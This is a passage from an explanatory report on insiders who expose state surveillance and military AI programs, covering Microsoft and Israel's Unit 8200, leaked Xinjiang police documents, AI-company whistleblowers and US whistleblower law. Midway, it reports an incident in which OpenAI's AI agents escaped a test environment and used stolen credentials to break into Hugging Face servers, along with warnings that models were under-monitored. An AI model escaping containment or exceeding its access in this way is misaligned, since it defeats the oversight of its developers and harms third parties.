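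Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), describes a new channel through which any employee can report possible misuse of the company's technology, anonymously if they wish. Microsoft promises not to retaliate against employees who use it. The channel would help an engineer who notices something suspicious in a customer's storage. It may help less if the engineer holds a foreign security clearance, because explaining the problem to headquarters could mean revealing the foreign government's secrets. Microsoft said it was reviewing how it manages such clearances in certain countries, but did not name Israel.

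The ynet article *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reported in July that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and called on colleagues to act.

### Withdrawal by a company and denial by an army

Unit 8200 lost a supplier through Microsoft's decision but apparently kept its recordings. The unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*. The EFF, a digital rights group, said Amazon had not acknowledged its request for information. Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI, including language translation, to the Defense Ministry.

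Microsoft also promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and periodic checks afterward. The head of its Israeli business and several other managers left, and Microsoft France took over supervision of the subsidiary. None of these departures appears in the June summary. In December 2025, shareholders had rejected a proposal to assess how well the company checks for human rights risks.

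Outside groups have kept pressing Microsoft. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other organizations asked it to suspend any business contributing to abuses by the Israeli military. On December 7, 2026, a coalition of legal groups sent a second warning about its remaining contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The same day, Yakın Doğu Haber's *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı* reported a complaint to the Dutch data protection authority. The complaint alleges that Microsoft's Dutch data center helped run an app that the Israeli army uses to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank. Because the data is in Europe, these groups can complain to a regulator there, which is roughly what the Israeli Justice Ministry had feared.

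Nobody outside the army had comparable power over Lavender. The army built and ran the system and held all its records, and no customer agreement or foreign regulator could force the army to open them. No published inquiry or court ruling is known to have tested the officers' account. The army had reportedly stopped bombing large numbers of junior militants in their homes before Abraham's article appeared, so the article can't have caused that change. His sources attributed the change partly to American pressure, and E. said the army had wanted to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

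## Leaked documents on algorithmic policing in Xinjiang

A Chinese official who objects to the surveillance of Xinjiang has no lawful way to report it to anyone outside the government. Xinjiang, in the far northwest of China, is home to nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The Communist Party controls the courts and the press there, and the police answer only to the Party. China has no equivalent of the inspectors general and congressional committees that can take complaints from American insiders. Giving state secrets to foreigners can bring life in prison, or death in the most serious cases. Yet between 2018 and 2022 outsiders obtained a police app, secret orders, a list of detainees and a large set of hacked files, so they have much better documents about police software in Xinjiang than about Israel's Lavender.

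### How the platform flagged people

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is software that combines personal data on everyone in Xinjiang and flags people to the police. A subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor supplied it. Human Rights Watch first described the platform in February 2018 from government purchasing records, and learned much more by reverse-engineering the mobile app that officers use to communicate with it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the group's report, explains the findings.

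The platform collects data from street cameras, checkpoints, package deliveries, electricity use, and "Wi-Fi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials add more data during compulsory home visits, including a person's height and the color of their car. The platform links all of this to the person's national identity number. When it flags something as abnormal, it sends an officer an alert to investigate. Using a phone registered to someone else, using unusually large amounts of electricity, or having a relative with foreign links could trigger an investigation. The app also listed 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

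Human Rights Watch obtained its copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a German security company, to examine the code. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see what officers had to ask and report but not how the central software chose people. Much of the system seemed to follow simple rules, such as ordering an investigation if a car's driver was not its registered owner.

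James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese government documents, described a more advanced system, calling the platform a "cybernetic brain" that substituted artificial intelligence for human judgment. The code that Human Rights Watch examined better supports the description of a simpler system, though neither account is based on an examination of the central software. Even with simple rules, officials could detain a great many people if they acted on every match.

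### One week in June 2017

The app did not show what happened to the people it flagged. Evidence of that came in November 2019, when the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 17 media partners published the China Cables. These included a nine-page manual for running detention camps and four short bulletins about the platform, all marked secret.

The third bulletin, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), covers southern Xinjiang from June 19 to 25, 2017. That week the platform gave local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons." Within the week, officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to "education and training", the government's term for the camps. They criminally detained another 706, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance, and could not yet detain 5,508.

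The bulletin also lists reasons why officials had not dealt with everyone. Some people had moved away, and others had died but their identity papers were still being used by someone else. Students and public officials were "difficult to handle." The committee called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered local leaders to keep looking, rather than treating these cases as errors in the data. Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, added a handwritten instruction to intensify the checks and report the results, so an officer who doubted a flag had little reason to dismiss it.

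One bulletin told officials to investigate people from Xinjiang who had become foreign citizens and applied for Chinese visas. The platform had found 1,535 of them, including 75 who were then in China. Another bulletin ordered checks on almost 2 million users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, for links to terrorist groups.

### Reasons for detention

Unlike the weekly totals, a spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture showed why the platform had picked out each of more than 2,000 people. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent it in 2018 to the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, which passed it to Human Rights Watch in August 2020.

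According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), officials detained people on the Aksu list for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones, or being "generally untrustworthy". One woman's entry listed a trip to Kashgar and a night in Hotan, another city in Xinjiang, both in 2013. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but accused no one in that group of committing or plotting violence. Most were only related to someone under suspicion.

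An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 how officers carried out the checks. Once local offices had arrest quotas, officers detained drunks, people who argued with neighbors and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. Later, officers grew tired or felt guilty and tried to clear people instead. They would ask a villager whether he had been working in the fields, wait for him to say yes, and enter that answer in the app. A leaked database could not have revealed these practices, because the app's records would have shown only a completed check. The account comes from one person, but it suggests that outsiders should not treat every entry in the police data as accurate.

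### The hacked police files

The last large disclosure came from an anonymous hacker, so no official had to take a risk. The hacker broke into police computers in two Xinjiang counties and gave tens of thousands of files to Adrian Zenz, a German researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) wrote that the hacker acted alone and attached no conditions, but nobody else can confirm this.

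The files covered about 286,000 people in Konasheher county, nearly its whole population, so Zenz could count detainees instead of extrapolating from a sample. He calculated that 12.3 to 12.7 percent of adults from the county's ethnic minorities were in camps, detention centers or prisons in 2018, or about 23,000 people, according to ICIJ. Other counties may have had quite different rates. The files also contained photographs of 2,884 detainees and speeches in which senior officials demanded that guards readily shoot people who tried to escape.

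A hacker can obtain far more material than one official could carry out, but usually cannot explain what the files mean or what is missing. These files also end in 2018. In October 2019 the regional authorities ordered local offices to move sensitive data to secure or offline systems and to remove evidence of people's detention status. The order may have been a response to research based on other internal files, which Zenz had begun publishing a few months earlier, and it probably made later disclosures harder.

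Very few insiders seem to have supplied documents. Zenz lists eight publications of internal or semi-public Xinjiang documents between November 2019 and spring 2022, and traces four of them to anonymous sources in the region. Two were installments of the Xinjiang Papers, a set of speeches and orders by senior leaders. The other two, the China Cables and a list of detainees from Karakax county, were halves of one file, according to the woman who passed them on. All four could therefore have come from two people, although Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents since 2014.

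### How outsiders checked the documents

None of these sources could appear in public, so researchers had to verify the documents independently. Mulvenon told ICIJ that the China Cables matched every template he had seen for classified Chinese documents. According to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*, two people who knew Zhu Hailun's signature recognized it on the documents. Former detainees corroborated some of the contents.

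The Aksu spreadsheet had no signature or stamp. Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who found 18 immediate relatives on it. Researchers also checked nearly 200 identity numbers against an official blacklist and found two matches. They found 14 of the list's 27 Chinese phone numbers on the messaging service WeChat. A search of court records for 20 people with listed convictions found nothing, though the court database is incomplete. In the most convincing test, researchers called a foreign number listed in the entry for a woman Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, and reached her sister. The entry said that police had flagged Ms. T over four calls from that number.

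Zenz compared the police files with satellite images, construction tenders and the data that cameras store with each photograph. Reporters from a group of news organizations independently checked the locations. Zenz conceded that someone could plant false documents to discredit research on Xinjiang, but argued that only the Chinese government could have produced so much consistent material. That argument is strong for the collection as a whole but weaker for individual items. Zenz acknowledged in ChinaFile that one official's speech was hard to corroborate fully from public information, although a local government website had published a summary with the same key phrases.

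The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news." It said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational centers whose trainees could go home regularly, and that there had been no terrorist incident in the region in three years. In 2022 the foreign ministry dismissed the police files as "cobbled-together material" from anti-China forces, according to DW's *China*. Beijing also attacked the scholars who had helped interpret the China Cables, as The Diplomat's *What the China Cables Tell Us About Xinjiang* (2019) describes.

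These replies do not address the specific evidence. The manual required double-locked dormitory doors and a stay of at least one year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that trainees went home regularly. Riots in the regional capital killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and attacks by Uyghurs killed dozens more from 2013 onward, but this violence would not explain why police detained someone because of a night in Hotan.

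### The cost to Asiye Abdulaheb and to relatives

Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur who had worked as a journalist in Xinjiang, was living in the Netherlands when she received the China Cables in June 2019. She was an intermediary. Someone in China had given the file to a person abroad, who sent it to her after others did not respond. The original source has never come forward, and their fate is not publicly known.

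Abdulaheb described the consequences to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London that spelled her name Abdulahad. Abdulahad (2022) said in *Witness Statement* that she had posted one page on Twitter to see how people would react. Two scholars asked her to take it down so that they could authenticate the documents. Strangers posing as well-known Uyghur journalists and activists soon asked her for the rest, and hackers attacked her phone, computer and email. Someone sent her a message in Uyghur threatening to kill her and leave her body in the trash bin at her door.

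In September 2019 her former husband, Jasur Abibula, was invited to Dubai by a childhood friend. Abibula told her that Chinese security agents took him into the desert and told him nobody would find his body there for decades. They offered him money and more contact with his children, and gave him a USB stick that would let them monitor her computer. The two took the stick to the Dutch police. Reporters could not independently verify Abibula's account, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, but it resembled other cases of Chinese pressure on Uyghurs in Europe.

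Abdulaheb told her story to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that December. Zenz said in ICIJ's *Uighur woman tells Dutch newspaper she shared leaked Chinese government documents* that the couple hoped publicity would protect them. The police later installed a security system in her home. She told the tribunal that she was still afraid but thought speaking out was worth it.

Exiles who speak out also put relatives in China at risk. In September 2018 Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur activist in the United States, criticized the camps at a public event in Washington. Her sister Gulshan, a retired doctor in Xinjiang, disappeared within days, and the family later learned that she had received a 20-year sentence. Chinese authorities detained three brothers of Shohret Hoshur, a Radio Free Asia reporter whose name one of the impostors had used with Abdulaheb.

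This pressure has continued. Gheni Uyghur (2026), in *The Netherlands Vows to Protect Uyghurs Against China's Transnational Harassment*, alleged that Chinese security personnel assaulted him in The Hague's city hall in February 2026, after years of death threats and the blackmail of his family. In April, the Dutch parliament passed a motion prompted by his case, with 116 of 150 votes. Reporters are targets too, and ICIJ has described digital intrusions against its staff and the communities it talks to. An investigator attributed these intrusions to China with high confidence.

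### Sanctions, import bans and continued buying

In October 2019, a month before the China Cables appeared, the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese police agencies and companies, including the camera maker Hikvision. In July 2020 it imposed financial sanctions on regional Party secretary Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun and the Xinjiang police, and described the platform by name. The European Union, Britain and Canada sanctioned Xinjiang officials in March 2021. China retaliated with sanctions, including some against Zenz.

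A US law that took effect in June 2022 bars goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove that no forced labor went into them. In 2024 the European Union adopted a broader ban on products of forced labor, which applies from December 2027. These laws address forced labor, not surveillance, but the leaks connected the two, since the camp manual told officials to place each group of "graduates" in jobs. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. That October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the finding.

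The influence of the leaks is hard to separate from that of satellite images, purchasing records and former detainees, who had described the camps earlier. China admitted in October 2018 that the centers existed, a year before the China Cables. In December 2019, two weeks after ICIJ published the Cables, the regional governor announced that all the trainees had graduated. Some camps closed, but many detainees went to formal prisons instead. In August 2026, Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) still called for a stronger international response to a decade of severe repression.

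The surveillance does not appear to have shrunk. The most recent evidence comes from the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a Washington research group that examined purchasing in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Its study drew on more than 300,000 government and company records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) reports that police were acquiring AI tools that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Hikvision and Uniview, another camera maker under US sanctions, remained major manufacturers of the equipment. China now makes so much of its own surveillance technology that export controls have less and less effect.

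The Chinese government created these records for its own purchasing, so nobody had to risk prison to supply them. They show what the police bought, but not whom the platform flags today or how many of those people the police detain.

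## Employees of AI companies who speak out

Employees of American technology companies have sometimes exposed and ended their employer's military AI work without anyone going to prison. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to use machine learning to identify vehicles, people and buildings in drone video. Google became a supplier that September but did not announce the contract. Employees who found out objected on internal mailing lists, and the news site Gizmodo reported the contract in March 2018. Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review and was meant for "non-offensive uses."

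More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. Leaked emails made the dispute worse. Managers had told staff that the work was worth $9 million, but in emails reported by The Intercept, executives expected it to grow to as much as $250 million a year. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would let the contract lapse in 2019. A week later, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

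Maven continued with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir, and by 2024 American forces were using it to help find targets for airstrikes in the Middle East. Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025. The protest kept Google out of Maven for several years but had little effect on the program.

Google's staff could organize against Maven because people without security clearances could find out about it. Some seem to have understood that this openness might not last. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine Google engineers had refused to build an "air gap," a physical separation between a customer's computers and all other networks. Google needed the air gap to win more sensitive military contracts.

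### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Anyone who refused could lose company equity they had already earned, and people who signed often could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted the company to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. This put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI let him keep the equity and released other former employees from the promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized and said he had not known about the clause.

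On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. VentureBeat reprinted the letter in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*.

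The signers asked AI companies for four commitments. The companies would stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They would let staff criticize them publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and they would not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

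Platformer complained that the signers called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. That was fair, but the signers were asking for permission to give details, and several were still employees who would have broken their contracts by doing so. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded that it welcomed rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members. Reports to either would still go to the company, so neither met the signers' demand for an independent recipient.

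The following month, anonymous insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects people who report to it, that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Five senators led by Brian Schatz then asked Altman about the contracts and pointed out that the company now worked with national security agencies, as Whistleblower Network News reported in *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

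OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024 for sharing a document that it alleged contained sensitive information. Aschenbrenner denied that it did and said he had removed anything sensitive before asking outside researchers for comments. He also said the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said OpenAI told him the memo was a reason for his dismissal.

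### The researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026

By the fall of 2026, leading AI researchers had far more power over their employers than most workers do. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, wrote that a few of these researchers had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that companies could not easily replace them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers openly criticized. Employees also said they had helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers on regulation. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several current employees publicly agreed with him.

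On October 1, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company was under pressure over an incident it had disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation.

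OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information." Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, noted that the company had not named the outside organization involved. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI could have had an ordinary security reason to worry, since a description of its internal systems might help an attacker without revealing anything about the safety of its models.

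The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors into the company (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). On October 9, OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

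Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job, and gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." Wang said an OpenAI technical error left her able to open an executive's email, and that she did so by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch (2026) gives Wang's and Balesni's accounts in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article highly critical of OpenAI. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, but OpenAI has not published evidence that contradicts these accounts.

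Wang's explanation does not involve sharing information outside the company, so OpenAI may have had a stronger case against one of the three than against another. It gave the same public reason for firing all of them.

Later in October, the Journal reported how OpenAI had investigated the researchers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, the company had checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI already knew Redwood, having given it and METR six days of access after the Hugging Face attack. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also simply for privacy. Because the setting deletes the messages, which would be the best evidence either way, its use can't show what the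 researchers told Greenblatt. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers." They asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They gave him until November 13 to answer the letter's 11 sets of questions.

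The Democrats' letter also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had answered a previous letter from Casar on August 31 without mentioning those warnings. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) had already called that answer insufficient because the company did not release the logs he had asked for.

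It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI answered the October letter, and no lawsuit by the researchers is publicly known. The Democrats were in the minority when they wrote, so they could not compel a reply. They take control of the House in January 2027, when their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

### Why a report to a safety group may have no protection

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted fairly but doubted that the researchers had legal protection as whistleblowers. In comments that Nolan quoted, he explained that existing law protects California whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that covered a disclosure to an outside AI safety organization, and thought there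 probably shouldn't be one.

Most California employees work at will, meaning their employer can fire them for any reason that is not illegal. If the researchers gave confidential information to an outside group without permission, OpenAI could probably fire them for it, even if the information revealed a serious danger.

Korbak could instead argue in a lawsuit that his conversations with METR were part of his job. He would then not need a whistleblower law to permit them, though he would still have to explain what made the dismissal unlawful. Any of the three could also argue that OpenAI used the outside contacts as a pretext for firing them over concerns they had raised with managers. California law protects some internal reports, but the case would then depend on the company's motive, which employees can rarely prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who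 lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

There are good reasons to agree with Bullock about outside groups. Anyone can found a safety organization, and a company cannot ensure that every such group protects its secrets. A broad right to share information with them could also help a competitor or a foreign government obtain it. But OpenAI itself had invited METR and Redwood to examine this incident because they had expertise that few government offices have. An investigator who learns only what executives approve is in much the same position as a congressional committee that relies on an agency's briefings. A law could protect contact with named, vetted evaluators without protecting every disclosure to a private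 group.

### California's law and the federal proposals

California passed the first US state law with protections specifically for staff at the most advanced AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. The bill had much wider coverage than California's law, and it had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors at its introduction.

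| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of nearly any private employer |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI rules | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
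| Who may receive a report outside the company | California's attorney general and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, and any member or committee of Congress |
| Who may receive it inside | Managers and certain colleagues with authority to act, plus an anonymous channel at large developers | Managers and colleagues with authority to act |
| Remedies | A lawsuit, a court order to stop the retaliation, and attorney's fees | A Labor Department complaint, then a jury trial; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
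| Status | In force | Not enacted |

The biggest difference is how severe a danger must be. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who expected a model to injure 30 people could not use this part of the law. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways listed in the text AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025): by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

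Under the Grassley bill, a danger to public safety, public health or national security need only be "substantial and specific." According to LawAI, this would fill a significant gap because a worker could report a danger without identifying any law the company had broken. The phrase comes from the law that protects most federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. They write that if an employee had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and told a government body, it is unclear whether current federal law would have protected that employee.

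SB 53 protects more safety disclosures than Sayidali and colleagues suggest. They describe it as protecting only those above the catastrophic threshold, but it also protects reports that a company has violated the state's frontier AI rules. Those rules require a large developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and they forbid materially false statements about the plan. If OpenAI had promised monitoring in its published plan and was not carrying it out, the two employees who warned about monitoring could have reported a violation without predicting any deaths.

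SB 53's narrow coverage is a more serious weakness. The law's protections apply to employees responsible for the risks of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The three researchers OpenAI fired might qualify, but an engineer who prepares models for military customers might not. The law also covers only companies that have trained a model using computing power above a very high threshold. Someone at a defense contractor that builds a targeting tool with another company's model would have to rely on other laws.

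For the employees it does cover, SB 53 makes internal reporting more useful than an ordinary hotline. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously and update them monthly on what the company has done. Officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, considered this channel a step forward, though she criticized the law more broadly. Anonymity may not protect someone on a team of five, because the content of the complaint can identify them.

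The Grassley bill is stronger on remedies. A worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if it had not reached a final decision within 180 days. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not remove them. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to go further by forbidding employers to discourage reports, as an SEC rule already does for securities violations. It also wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Like SB 53, the bill as written would not have protected a disclosure to METR or Redwood.

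The Grassley bill has not advanced since its introduction. BillTrack50 listed its referral to the Senate's health and labor committee on May 15, 2025, as the last action. The bill and its House companion will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. When Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, the proposal had not had a vote, and they considered the amendment its best chance of getting one. They credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's original text already included independent contractors. Even if the Senate adopts the amendment, House and Senate negotiators could drop it from the final bill.

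The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan proposal on AI policy that was still a draft in August 2026, has its own whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues considered Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals. They found that the draft shared some of the other proposals' strengths, but only "to an extent." These strengths include protecting people who reasonably believe they are reporting a problem even if they are wrong, covering both internal and external reports, and barring forced arbitration.

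While these proposals are pending, most AI workers outside California depend on older laws that address particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may protect employees of publicly traded companies whose reports involve securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An employee could try to bring a safety problem under that law by showing that the company had misled its investors about it.

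### When the information is classified

The laws and bills for AI employees deal mainly with company secrets. A 2016 federal law already lets a worker give a trade secret to a government official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. No similar general permission covers classified information, so an engineer who wants to disclose it outside the program has to use a special procedure such as the urgent-concern route.

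SB 53 does not help much with this problem. It allows employees to report to California's attorney general, among others, but a state law cannot authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets, and state officials normally have no clearance for a military program. The act requires state officials to strongly consider national security before they pass an employee's report to anyone else, but this does not protect the engineer from prosecution for sending the report.

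A report to a federal authority, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, would be safer, but its subject might still fall outside the law. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government." It also does not mention privacy, so an engineer who found that an agency was illegally searching Americans' messages with a model could not call this a catastrophic risk. The case of an AI weapon that killed civilians would be less clear, because the engineer might have to show that the government's use was unlawful, and the legal opinion that would settle the point could be secret.

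The Grassley bill covers these subjects better. It would cover illegal surveillance using AI as a violation of federal law "related to" the use of AI, and it also lists dangers to national security. But it protects a worker only for a "lawful act" and has no clause on classified information. An engineer who gave secret documents to a member of Congress could argue that the bill makes the disclosure lawful by listing "any Member of Congress" as a recipient. The government could answer that the bill does not amend the Espionage Act, and that Congress has written a detailed procedure when it has wanted intelligence employees to bring it secrets. The government seems more likely to win, because the word "lawful" would add little if choosing a listed recipient were enough to make a disclosure lawful.

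Under that reading, an engineer who sends classified evidence to an ordinary member's office could lose the bill's protection and also face prosecution. The engineer would still be protected from being fired for giving the evidence to a cleared manager on the same program. A defense bill amendment with nearly identical wording would leave the same gap, even though many of the people who need an answer work on defense contracts.

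Protection against the employer may not be enough. If an agency suspended the engineer's clearance, the company could truthfully say that it had no classified work for them to do, and *Egan* would probably keep a judge from examining the agency's reasons. The government might also invoke the state secrets privilege in the engineer's lawsuit against the company.

Employees can still object to what is already public. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work at OpenAI, resigned over the company's negotiations with the Pentagon. She cited "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization," according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns over concerns about surveillance of Americans*. She did not need to reveal a secret, because Sam Altman was discussing the arrangement publicly. Her resignation drew attention to how the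 military might use OpenAI's models, but she did not claim to know how it was using them.

### What a supplier can see

AI companies may know little about how a government uses their models. Microsoft, for example, investigated its Israeli military customer without opening the customer's files. A company may learn even less when an American agency runs its model on a classified network. The network is separate from the public internet, so the company's usual monitoring does not work unless the agency allows some version of it inside, and the agency keeps the records of what users asked the model. The contract may let a few cleared company employees maintain the system, but the agency decides what they can look at, and they cannot tell uncleared colleagues what they see.

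SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, but it does not require them to monitor what customers do. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but a company that cannot see its customer's network may never discover one. Developers may also remove material from the safety documents they publish to protect national security. They must describe and justify the omission where they can and keep the full version for five years.

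Company staff are more likely to know what an agency asked for than what it did. They negotiate the contract's limits on use, adapt the model to the agency's data, and sometimes change which requests it refuses. An engineer asked to remove a model's refusal to identify people in intercepted messages would have good reason to wonder about the purpose. Under the Grassley bill, the engineer would need only a reasonable belief that something was wrong to report the request to a cleared manager, without proof of how the agency used the model.

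## How likely an insider is to reveal a secret AI program

Most people who know a secret keep it. About 30,000 people worked at the NSA when Snowden left with its documents, and none of the others did the same. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, by David Robert Grimes (2016), is the best-known attempt to estimate how often insiders reveal a secret. Grimes wanted to show why a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come out long ago. His method also gives a rough first estimate for a secret AI program, but the result depends heavily on one number that nobody knows well.

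### Grimes's formula

Suppose N people know a secret and each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then:

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

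For small groups, doubling the number of people has almost the same effect as doubling the number of years. For very large groups, the formula slightly understates the risk because the yearly rate can never exceed one. Even if a billion people knew the secret, the formula would give only a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year.

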